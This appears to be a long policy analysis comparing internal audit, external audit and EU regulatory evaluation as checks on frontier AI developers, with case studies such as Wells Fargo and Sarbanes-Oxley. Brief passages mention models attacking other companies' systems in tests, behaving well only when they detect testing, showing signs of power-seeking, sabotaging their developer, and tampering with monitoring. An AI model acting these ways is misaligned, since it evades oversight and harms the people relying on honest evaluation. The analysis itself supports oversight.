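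Article 92 of the AI Act (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*) lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It may do this to check compliance only if the information it has requested from the developer is insufficient, so a compliance case starts from the developer's own evidence. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Before requesting access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards.

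Detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get as much access to a model as the developer's employees have, including its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

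The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It selects them through an open call, from its scientific panel or through public procurement, and reviews their contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) explicitly distinguishes these experts from the evaluators whom developers hire under the Code. One organisation could in principle do both kinds of work, but a recent contract with a developer would count against it when the Commission assessed its independence.

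So far the AI Office has relied on requests and conversations. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its tool of first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some questions concerned independent external evaluations. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other companies' systems during tests. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). No Article 92 evaluation appears to have become public by early December.

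Staffing may limit how often the AI Office can use this power. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With too few evaluators, the office would have to rely on developers' own tests more often than the law intends.

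### Self-assessment and outside certification of high-risk systems

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. There are two main routes for this assessment.

Under Annex VI, called "internal control", the maker carries out the whole assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the system's technical documentation against rules such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules. This differs from internal audit because the Act does not require the people who do the checks to be independent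 of management or to report to the board, so the team that built a hiring tool could also assess it.

Under Annex VII, a notified body (an outside organisation that a national authority has designated) examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation. It starts from the maker's test results and, if they do not satisfy it, can demand more tests or run its own. It can see the training and test data, and the model itself if it has exhausted other reasonable ways of verifying conformity. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and returns for periodic audits.

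The route depends on how the system is used. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed the dates on which these duties begin.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| **Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition** | The maker or a notified body, at the maker's choice, if the maker has fully applied recognised standards or EU specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
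| **Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring** | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| **AI covered by EU product law, such as in medical devices or lifts** | Whoever assesses the product under that law | 2 August 2028 |

Biometric systems are the only listed uses for which the AI Act itself may require assessment by an outside body, known as a notified body. For some sensitive buyers, including the police and immigration authorities, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead. The recognised standards that would let makers assess their own biometric systems are late, which is one reason the European Parliament and Council postponed the dates on which the requirements apply. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, every maker of a new biometric system will need outside certification.

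Product law normally determines who assesses AI in regulated products. If that law lets a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body by applying recognised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. Adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside body. The amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary procedure, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

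The amendment made the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment required of a high-risk system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The company still pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly.

Few of these rules address the catastrophic risks that frontier AI frameworks cover. For example, a certificate for a face-recognition product does not show whether the model behind it could help someone build a weapon.

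### One cycle of ISO/IEC 42001 certification

Developers can also voluntarily seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation manages its use or development of AI. It resembles older standards for quality and information security, and certification follows the same three-year cycle.

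If the developer in the running example wants a certificate, it first decides which products and offices the management system covers. It then assesses their risks, chooses controls and explains why it left out any controls on the standard's list. Next, it must carry out an internal audit to check whether the system meets the standard and the company's own rules, and whether it works in practice. The auditors must be objective and impartial, so in effect they cannot audit their own work. They report to the relevant managers.

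Senior management then reviews the system, considering the audit results, earlier failures and changes in the company's circumstances, and decides what to improve. The company is ready for an outside certifier only after these steps.

The certifier audits the company in two stages. In stage 1 it reads the documents and checks whether the company has planned and carried out its internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2 it interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system works. It might pick several products, ask for their risk assessments and follow a few complaints from receipt to resolution. The company must correct any major failure before it can get the certificate. Someone who was not on the audit team makes the final decision on certification.

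The certifier returns at least once in each of the next two years for a smaller surveillance audit, which again covers internal audits and management reviews. Before the three years are up, it does a fuller audit to renew the certificate. The certifier therefore draws on internal audit at every visit, but it also takes its own samples. The general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, bars them from doing internal audits for clients they certify. A certifier that has done a company's internal audits should normally wait at least two years before certifying the same management system.

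ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Audit teams and the people who review their reports and decide on certificates need to understand both AI and auditing. The standard also covers how much time a certifier should spend on an audit, since a quick visit to a company with dozens of AI systems could miss a lot.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a weaker internal audit than the IIA's standards do. It doesn't require a chief audit executive, a board-approved budget or a direct reporting line to the board. A company could keep its certificate by having a few trained employees from other departments do the audit once a year. Still, a developer with no internal audit function would have to start checking its own management system regularly, which is more than the American laws require.

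Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate shows that an outside body found a working system for managing AI risks within the stated scope, but not that a particular model is safe. The standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities, and the company decides how much risk it will accept. The certifier doesn't have to try to get weapons instructions out of the model. If the unmonitored coding tool were outside the certificate's scope or not in the sample, the certifier could miss it without doing anything wrong.

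### Compliance officers and yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The closest European parallel with both a compulsory internal function and a yearly independent audit is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Their providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children.

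Article 41 requires each of these companies to have a compliance function independent of its operations. The head of this function must be a senior manager with no other role, who reports directly to the company's management body and can warn it about risks. The company cannot remove the head without that body's approval. These protections resemble those of a chief audit executive, but the job belongs to the second line. Compliance officers make sure the company identifies and reduces its risks, advise staff on the law and monitor compliance. They also organise and supervise the company's side of the independent audit, so the outside auditor deals mainly with a team whose work it is examining.

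Under Article 37, the company pays for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gets access to all relevant data and premises and may question staff. In the previous 12 months, it must not have provided the company with other services related to the audited matters, and it may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. It rates the company's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends changes unless the rating is "positive". The company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations, or to explain why it won't. It must publish this report and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report, with redactions where the law allows them.

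Under the Commission's detailed audit rules, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, the company describes its internal controls for each duty before the audit starts, along with the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance and its own view of the risks. The auditor then does a separate analysis, using a method from financial auditing that divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts: the risks that a breach occurs, that the company's controls miss it, and that the auditor's tests miss it too.

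Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance of a breach of some duty and that the company's controls would miss 20% of such breaches. The chance of an uncorrected breach is then 10%. To reduce the chance of overlooking one to 5%, the auditor's tests must catch at least half of the breaches that the controls miss. If the controls would miss 80% of breaches, the chance of an uncorrected one is 40%, and the tests must catch at least seven out of eight. The rules do not prescribe these figures, and in practice auditors use rougher categories, but the reasoning is the same. Good controls reduce outside testing but do not replace it, and the auditor must still reach its own conclusion with "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute.

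Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Meta and Google, KPMG auditing TikTok and FTI Consulting auditing X. The auditors found breaches, and several platforms received a negative overall opinion. One failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a gap in a platform's advertising archive could produce the same result as a poor assessment of risks to children. Readers have to look at the conclusions on individual duties to tell such failures apart.

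Two papers criticised these audits before the first reports appeared. *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) warned that a handful of very large clients could capture the auditors they choose and pay. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) raised the concern that traditional audit firms would impose standardised methods and displace more ambitious tests of how algorithms affect society. The negative opinions are evidence against the fear that paid auditors would simply approve their clients. The second concern is harder to dismiss, because the DSA rarely sets a measurable standard for reducing systemic risk, and an auditor without one may fall back on the company's own benchmarks.

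Some auditors also declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An auditor might reasonably not want to prejudge a regulator's case, but the missing conclusions left readers without an independent view on some of the most contested questions.

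## The case for building on internal audit

The European code of practice puts internal assurance first and makes outside assurance conditional. People who favour a strong internal audit function would keep roughly that order, using outside auditors to complement a team that works inside the company all year.

Much of their case rests on access and timing. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, so three could come out between one yearly audit and the next. Developers also use new models internally before release, when few outsiders can see them. An internal team could examine a decision in the week the company makes it, then check a month later whether the company had fixed any problems it found.

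### Schuett's argument and the limits he admits

Schuett expects internal audit to find weaknesses in how a developer manages risk, starting with its evaluations. A developer may never test for a particular dangerous capability, and laboratory results may not hold in the real world. The researchers who run the tests often build the model too, so they may play down a worrying result. A model may also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

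Internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and ask what other developers test for. They could try to predict later results from early ones, to learn how far the results generalise. They could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. If they had the technical skill, they could probe the model for deception themselves.

Several frameworks commit the developer to pause if its safeguards are too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. Internal auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to check whether the judgement was honest, while an outside auditor who arrived months later might have only the minutes to work from.

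Schuett also thinks that internal audit would give directors a more accurate picture of the company. He cites OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because directors felt that he had withheld information and lied to them. Altman returned within days and most of those directors left. Schuett uses the episode to show that a gap between what directors and executives know can have serious consequences, though he doesn't claim that internal audit would have prevented it.

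He also suggests a less usual role for internal audit, as a contact point for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer thinks that a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. Internal audit does not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. The details also stay inside the company, which matters if someone outside could use them to cause harm.

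Schuett's evidence that internal audit works comes from studies of other industries, which associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The association is weak support, because well-run companies may be more likely to invest in internal audit. The studies also don't cover AI developers.

Schuett admits that internal audit would slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an internal auditor who found flaws in the methods could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such delays may be in a company's interest, citing Alphabet's loss of $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example only loosely supports his argument, since an internal auditor checking risk controls might well have missed a wrong answer in a demonstration.

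Executives can also use informal influence to control internal audit, even if the organisation chart shows it as independent. Schuett therefore also wants outside assurance, including audits of whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. He doesn't want to rely on developers to act voluntarily, and thinks regulation may eventually have to require an internal audit function.

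The benefits also depend on skilled staff, and few candidates know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. Outside audit firms face the same shortage, so it is a weak reason to prefer them.

### Auditing the model, its systems and its governance

Gomez and colleagues base a design on the general argument, dividing an internal auditor's possible work into three layers. The table shows how these layers apply to the developer in the running example.

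| | What the auditors would check | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | How often to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | How often the model gives dangerous help, and how many such answers its filters miss | Fast, as people find new ways around safeguards | High; can hold up a release | Every three to six months where the risk is highest |
| **Systems** | Whether monitoring covers every product, who can reach the model weights, how staff respond to incidents | More slowly | Medium | Yearly for stable controls, more often or continuously for changing ones |
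| **Governance** | Who approves a release and on what information, and whether the company follows its framework | Slowest | Low | Yearly |

No layer of audit is enough alone. An audit of governance might find that the right committee approved the new coding tool but miss that nobody had connected the tool to the monitoring system. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit bureau, which had policies for handling security incidents but left a known software flaw unpatched until hackers exploited it in 2017. An audit of the systems could have caught either problem, but it can't show how often a model itself gives dangerous help.

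The main limit on how often audits can run is the time they take from the people being audited. Each audit requires weeks of interviews, document requests and follow-up, partly with the engineers who maintain the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues would keep a yearly cycle, add unscheduled six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or a sudden change, and automate some checks on systems. In the example, software could compare the list of live products with the list of monitored ones every night, though someone would still have to audit the software.

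The audit plan needs revising too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors following a plan written that summer could have been focusing on the wrong things by the end of the year.

### An employee in charge, with outside specialists

A developer can employ all its internal auditors, outsource the whole service, or keep its own team and bring in specialists for particular jobs. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can call on outsiders.

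Internal auditors employed by the company can work inside its secure systems and learn how its teams operate, but the public may doubt their independence. An outside provider can start quickly and brings experience from other companies, but it knows the technology less well, needs the company to share more sensitive material, and may hope to sell the company consulting services. Monzo, a British online bank, started by outsourcing all of its internal audit in 2018, moved to a mix of employees and outside providers, and did most of the work in-house by 2024.

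A permanent head of internal audit can track the company's risks and check whether managers fix what the auditors found. The head can also hire a biologist for one audit and a network security specialist for the next. The most sensitive material can stay with employees, or even with the head alone.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models shows how outsiders can work under such limits. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions, rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly, and identified where the evidence was strong or limited. This was an external review, but a chief audit executive could use specialists in the same way. But a specialist who cannot see the evidence has to rely on an employee who can. If management has captured that employee, the specialist may only make a wrong conclusion seem more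 credible.

Internal auditors need wide access for the arrangement to work. They can report what the company intends from policies and organisation charts. They can judge whether a control is well designed from procedures and system documents, but they need interviews, incident records and logs to tell whether it works. A developer could limit the risk of leaks by letting auditors inspect the most sensitive material in a closed environment for a limited time and recording what they do there. If the company refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

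They rate this mixed model as the best balance between independence, skill and security, though it requires more coordination. The ratings are their own judgements, drawn from auditing standards and other industries, and don't settle which arrangement would work best at an AI developer.

### The developers' own position

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) similarly holds that third-party assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. Its reasons are that internal teams know their systems deeply and that few outside organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments.

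The report describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's results, for instance by repeating a test in which a model fell just short of a danger threshold. They can investigate the same question using methods they choose. They can also supply expertise and labour that the developer lacks, which is useful but does little to check the developer's claims.

The Forum's members are the developers, who would benefit from a rule that keeps outsiders in a supporting role. The report also lets the developer decide when outside assessment is appropriate and how deep it should go. Still, Brundage and colleagues, who want far more demanding outside audits, agree with the basic claim, so it isn't merely self-serving.

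The Forum's report gives less support for building on internal audit than it may seem to. It covers assessments of models and explicitly excludes broader AI auditing. The internal processes it describes are mostly the work of the teams that test models and build safeguards, not of internal audit.

### How to make an employee independent

Internal auditors are employees, so their independence depends on who can punish or reward them. Under the IIA's standards, a chief executive who wanted to dismiss a troublesome chief audit executive would have to persuade the board. The board's control of the budget also matters, because a manager who couldn't dismiss the auditor might otherwise cut the money for testing models and leave only enough to review documents.

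Auditors' pay is a harder problem, because management often handles it and can use it to put pressure on them. Gomez and colleagues would not give auditors incentives tied to developing or releasing models. At an AI company, that should probably rule out shares as well as bonuses, since an auditor whose savings are in company stock could lose a lot of money by delaying a release. But a developer that gave its auditors no shares might struggle to recruit the few people who could do the job.

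Cooling-off periods stop people from auditing their own work. An engineer who helped design the monitoring system could join internal audit but, under the IIA's standards, usually couldn't audit that system for at least a year. In a small team, this could rule out the only person who understood the system, which is another reason to have outside specialists available.

These safeguards make the auditor answer to the board, so the board's own independence matters. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes Anthropic's unusual structure, in which a trust with five financially disinterested trustees can generally elect and remove most of the directors. A chief audit executive there would answer to a board with less reason than most to put profit first. But the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to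 stockholders, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### What went wrong at Wells Fargo

Internal audit can fail badly even with a good reporting line, as it did at Wells Fargo. Thousands of the American bank's employees, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee. The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), ruled on his conduct in January 2025. Its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) describes in detail what his team knew.

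Internal audit knew a lot about the bank's sales violations. In March 2013 the bank's investigators told a committee that included Julian that these violations were the second most common kind of case. Julian passed this on to Paul McLinko, who ran audits of the branch business, and asked what audit was doing about it. The Los Angeles Times published two articles on the problem later that year, and Julian raised it with a committee of managers. In November McLinko received a notice that investigators suspected 177 bankers of one kind of cheating and that 30 had already lost their jobs. He admitted that he hadn't read all of it and hadn't told Julian.

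Yet from 2014 to 2016 internal audit never tested how branches controlled sales when they opened accounts. It audited telephone and online sales instead. It planned one audit of account opening in branches that would have covered sales practices, but in October 2015 McLinko approved removing sales practices from the scope. Julian testified that he did not learn of this until March 2016.

The board received a more reassuring account. In May 2015, shortly after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, Julian told the board's risk committee that audit work had found no systemic problems. Reports to the audit committee in November 2015 and February 2016 still described the planned branch audit as focusing on account opening and sales practices, although McLinko had already removed sales practices from it. In October 2015 the auditors concluded internally that the bank needed to manage sales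 practices better, but Julian did not tell the board. He first reported a "weak" rating in May 2017, after the bank had ended the sales goals.

McLinko had also grown too close to the managers he audited. He told his staff he wanted these managers to consider the auditors "more of a partner", promised executives that reports to the board committee would contain no surprises, and let the branch business's risk officer change a draft audit report.

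Julian argued that he had told the board what he knew, that directors had also heard about the problem from others, and that his team had monitored the business while its controls were changing. The acting Comptroller answered that a chief auditor must report a problem even when others already know about it, and that monitoring a business does not test whether its controls work. He also rejected the defence that only the IIA's standards applied, since banks face stricter rules. He found both men reckless and fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million.

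Three months later, under new leadership, the regulator settled for far less. An OCC news release (2025) reported that Julian agreed to pay $100,000 and McLinko $50,000, and that both accepted personal cease-and-desist orders. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reported that neither admitted wrongdoing. The settlement ended their appeal, so no appeals court ruled on the findings. Julian's penalty was less than 1% of the more than $12 million he had earned from the bank between 2012 and 2016.

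In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian says a statement he made in 2018 had the benefit of hindsight. That is a fair point about how obvious the scale of the fraud was in 2013, but it is less convincing for late 2015, when his own team had privately concluded that the bank needed to do better.

Radical Compliance's *Fines Cut for Ex-Wells Fargo Execs* summarises another reason some auditors saw the case as unfair: an internal auditor can't fire staff or force the board to act, and can only resign or go to the regulator, at great risk to their career. This is true, but the OCC mainly charged Julian with failing to test a known risk and failing to report it, and he had the power to test and report it.

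The Wells Fargo scandal is evidence that a reporting line to the board is not enough, though one case can't show how often internal audit fails, and successes rarely make the news. The bank's auditors had plenty of access, but they failed in what they chose to test and what they told the directors. An AI developer could guard against the same failure by requiring its chief audit executive to get the board's approval before dropping a high-risk subject from an audit. An outsider could also check each year whether the audit plan covered the company's biggest risks. Neither measure would replace the regulator that can read bank auditors' emails and fine them personally, and no American law or bill on frontier AI creates an equivalent for a developer's internal auditors.

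### What developers have now

Internal audit of safety looks rare among AI developers, though the evidence is thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, and seven of the twelve scored zero for the involvement of internal audit. These scores measure what the documents commit a company to, not whether it has a working internal audit team.

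Only Anthropic's framework described in detail a role like that of a dedicated risk executive, though G42's, Cohere's and Microsoft's mentioned a related role. Such an executive belongs to the second line and would not replace internal audit. The median score for risk governance as a whole was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice in use at any competitor on each point would have scored 75%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying existing practices.

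A company may have internal auditors even if its framework doesn't mention them. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies, so Google, Meta and Microsoft very likely have auditors who examine their finances and ordinary business risks. But those auditors may not examine safeguards against biological weapons.

Anthropic has a team whose job is to show how the company's methods for aligning its models could fail. The team reviewed the 2025 report on sabotage, and it does some of what an internal auditor would do. Internal audit in the strict sense reports to the board, and it is unclear whether this team does.

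The scores predate the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised an internal team to check their controls. It is not clear whether any of them has since created a team, given the job to existing compliance staff or changed nothing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to accept embedded evaluators, but they would work for an outside body. A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its internal audit charter, naming its chief audit executive and listing the safety risks in its audit plan, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

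## The case for external audit as the main check

A developer that published its internal audit charter would show outsiders that it had internal auditors, but outsiders would still have to take the auditors' conclusions on trust. Supporters of external audit as the main check think the public, insurers and regulators need a conclusion from someone who doesn't work for the company.

The leading proponents of external audit want to keep internal audit. Homewood and colleagues describe internal and third-party reviews as "complements rather than substitutes", and Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to keep checking themselves. They disagree with people who would build on internal audit about whose verdict others should rely on. Brundage and colleagues grant that an internal audit function can have some independence from product teams, but consider it "insufficiently independent to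 provide credible assurance" on its own.

An insurer, for example, can't easily price a risk on the word of the company that wants the policy, and some insurers now exclude harm from AI altogether. Competing developers need assurance too. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Credible evidence that a competitor was keeping its safeguards could reduce the pressure on other developers to weaken their own.

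### Where the argument comes from

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) made the argument in *Outsider Oversight* before most developers had a frontier AI framework. They were writing about algorithms that screen tenants, rank job applicants or recognise faces. They objected that lawmakers were relying on audits that companies would commission, carry out, pay for and control.

One objection to relying on internal audit is that internal auditors look mainly for risks to the company, such as lawsuits and unhappy customers. A company that sells policing software pays attention to the police who buy it, but may overlook the people they use it on. Internal auditors may also prefer problems that are easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue of concentrating on statistical fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation and whether their products worked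 at all.

Conflicts of interest are another objection to relying on internal audit. Google dismissed researchers on an internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. But these research teams answered to management, so the examples show less about internal auditors who can take their concerns to the board.

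Raji and colleagues also show that outsiders can find what official testers miss. NIST, the American standards agency, regularly tested face-recognition software but for years did not compare results across demographic groups. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, drew attention to the problem with its own audit, Gender Shades. By 2019 it was clear that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

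However, hiring an outsider is not enough. The paper compares 13 audit schemes, from organic food to nursing homes. Ten use third parties, and in six of those the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. If the company also decides what the auditor may examine, and little happens after the report, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself.

The Illinois audit does fairly well by this test because the law sets the scope, grants access and requires publication. The White House accord does worse because it leaves access and publication to the company.

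### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues apply the argument to frontier AI. They want outsiders to verify a developer's claims and assess its practices, in audits that cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Supporters of external audit want auditors to examine the whole company because a sound test of one part can give a misleading picture of the rest. A developer may guard its flagship model well while staff use an unreleased one with far wider permissions. It may loosen a filter the week after the auditor tested it. Or it may protect its public product but store the model weights on a poorly secured server, where a thief could steal them and then run the model without any safeguards.

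How far a reader can trust an audit depends on how much the auditor took on trust. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| | Time | What the auditor can see and do | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | Tests several versions of one system; reads some internal documents; interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
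| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months at least | Tests several systems with safeguards removed; repeats some of the company's own tests; reads decision records; interviews staff across the company | Problems in areas it did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | Has full access to all models; monitors them continuously; can examine any decision or process | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
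| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Uses several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose the developer in the running example still hasn't connected its new coding tool to the monitoring system. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the company's list of monitored products and miss the tool. An AAL-2 auditor could compare release records with monitoring logs, and would find the gap if the tool was in the sample. At AAL-3, automated checks on everything the company deploys should find it soon after launch. AAL-4 is for a tool that someone has hidden on purpose. The paper suggests this level might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

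Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The cost estimates are also guesses, but they suggest that a large developer has little financial reason to refuse an audit. For a company just above the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a year's revenue. The time engineers spend answering the auditor's questions may be a more serious burden.

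The levels measure access and effort. The paper has no data on how many failures an audit at each level would catch, and for the upper two levels no such data could exist yet.

An AAL-3 auditor would come close to replacing internal audit in practice. It would review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happened, work that supporters of internal audit say only insiders can do. A company paying for this might reasonably ask why it also needed its own team. One answer is that the board would still want auditors who worked for it, whom it could send to look into matters the external auditor had no reason to examine.

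### A smaller step: checking the developer's promises

Homewood and colleagues propose a compliance review by an outsider, which is narrower and which a developer could begin sooner. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews by the time the paper appeared in 2025.

No single kind of firm has all the necessary skills. The paper rates the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly on managing risk, reviewing compliance, public reputation and protecting sensitive information, but low on AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know AI well but have never done compliance reviews. Security auditors can find technical weaknesses but may know little about how a company governs itself. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and in many places legal privilege would protect what they learn, though this could keep the findings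 from the public.

The paper therefore suggests pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm or other specialists. The accounting firm could hire the specialists as subcontractors, which would leave one firm in charge. If the developer hired them separately, the firms could blame one another for anything they missed.

The reviewer could use four kinds of information, and each would reveal something different about the promise to review suspicious conversations within a day:

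- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is responsible for the promise.
- Procedural information, such as internal instructions and reports, shows how the company intends staff to keep it.
- Operational information, such as interviews and direct observation, shows what the human reviewers do when 500 alerts arrive on a Friday afternoon.
- Technical information, such as system logs, shows how long each review took.

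The last two kinds would be the most likely to reveal the three-week delay, but they are also the most sensitive. Reviewers could leak them or store them where an attacker could find them.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. In the "minimalist" package, an accounting firm reads structural documents, and the company announces that a review took place. In the "more ambitious" package, an accounting firm and an evaluation firm also study procedures and interview staff. The company publishes the overall result and sends a summary to major customers, industry bodies and government. In the "comprehensive" package, the reviewers use all four kinds of information. The public gets the summary, and major customers, industry bodies and government get more detail in confidence.

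The paper describes the first two packages as within reach for a leading developer's first review. But the minimalist package would do little to support the argument that external audit should be the main check, because the reviewers would see much less than a competent internal auditor and outsiders might not learn the result. The middle package is probably the least demanding one that would give the public a reason to trust the reviewer over the company.

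### What an auditor adds to management's word

American company accounts are one place to test whether an outside check adds anything. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the management of every public company to report each year on whether its controls over financial reporting work. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must also test those controls and give its own opinion, called an attestation.

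Some companies need only management's report, without an auditor's attestation. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists the exemptions. A company is exempt if investors hold less than $75 million of its publicly traded shares, or less than $700 million if its yearly revenue is below $100 million. Many newly listed companies are also exempt for up to five years.

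In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated what the exemption saved and what it cost. They compared how fast audit fees grew at exempt and non-exempt companies. They also estimated how many exempt companies had wrongly reported that their controls worked, and tracked the later earnings and share prices of the companies they suspected.

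The legal blog Free Writings (2018) summarises the results for 5,302 exempt companies. Of those that reported effective controls, about 9.3% actually had ineffective ones. An auditor's attestation would have lowered that share to an estimated 5.8%, preventing more than a third of the false reports.

The exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, or about $73,000 each. Ge and colleagues compare these savings with two costs. Companies that had misreported their controls, and so hadn't fixed them, earned $719 million less than they otherwise would have. Their share prices also took longer to reflect the problems, which delayed a fall of $935 million in their combined market value.

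The shares would have fallen anyway, so the second figure isn't a loss in the same sense as the first. The people harmed were those who bought them at too high a price in the meantime. Even without the second figure, the estimated cost of the exemption was nearly twice the saving. The estimate of the saving is probably too low, though, because it leaves out the staff time an attestation takes. The saving also went to the shareholders of every exempt company, while the cost fell on the shareholders of the few that misreported.

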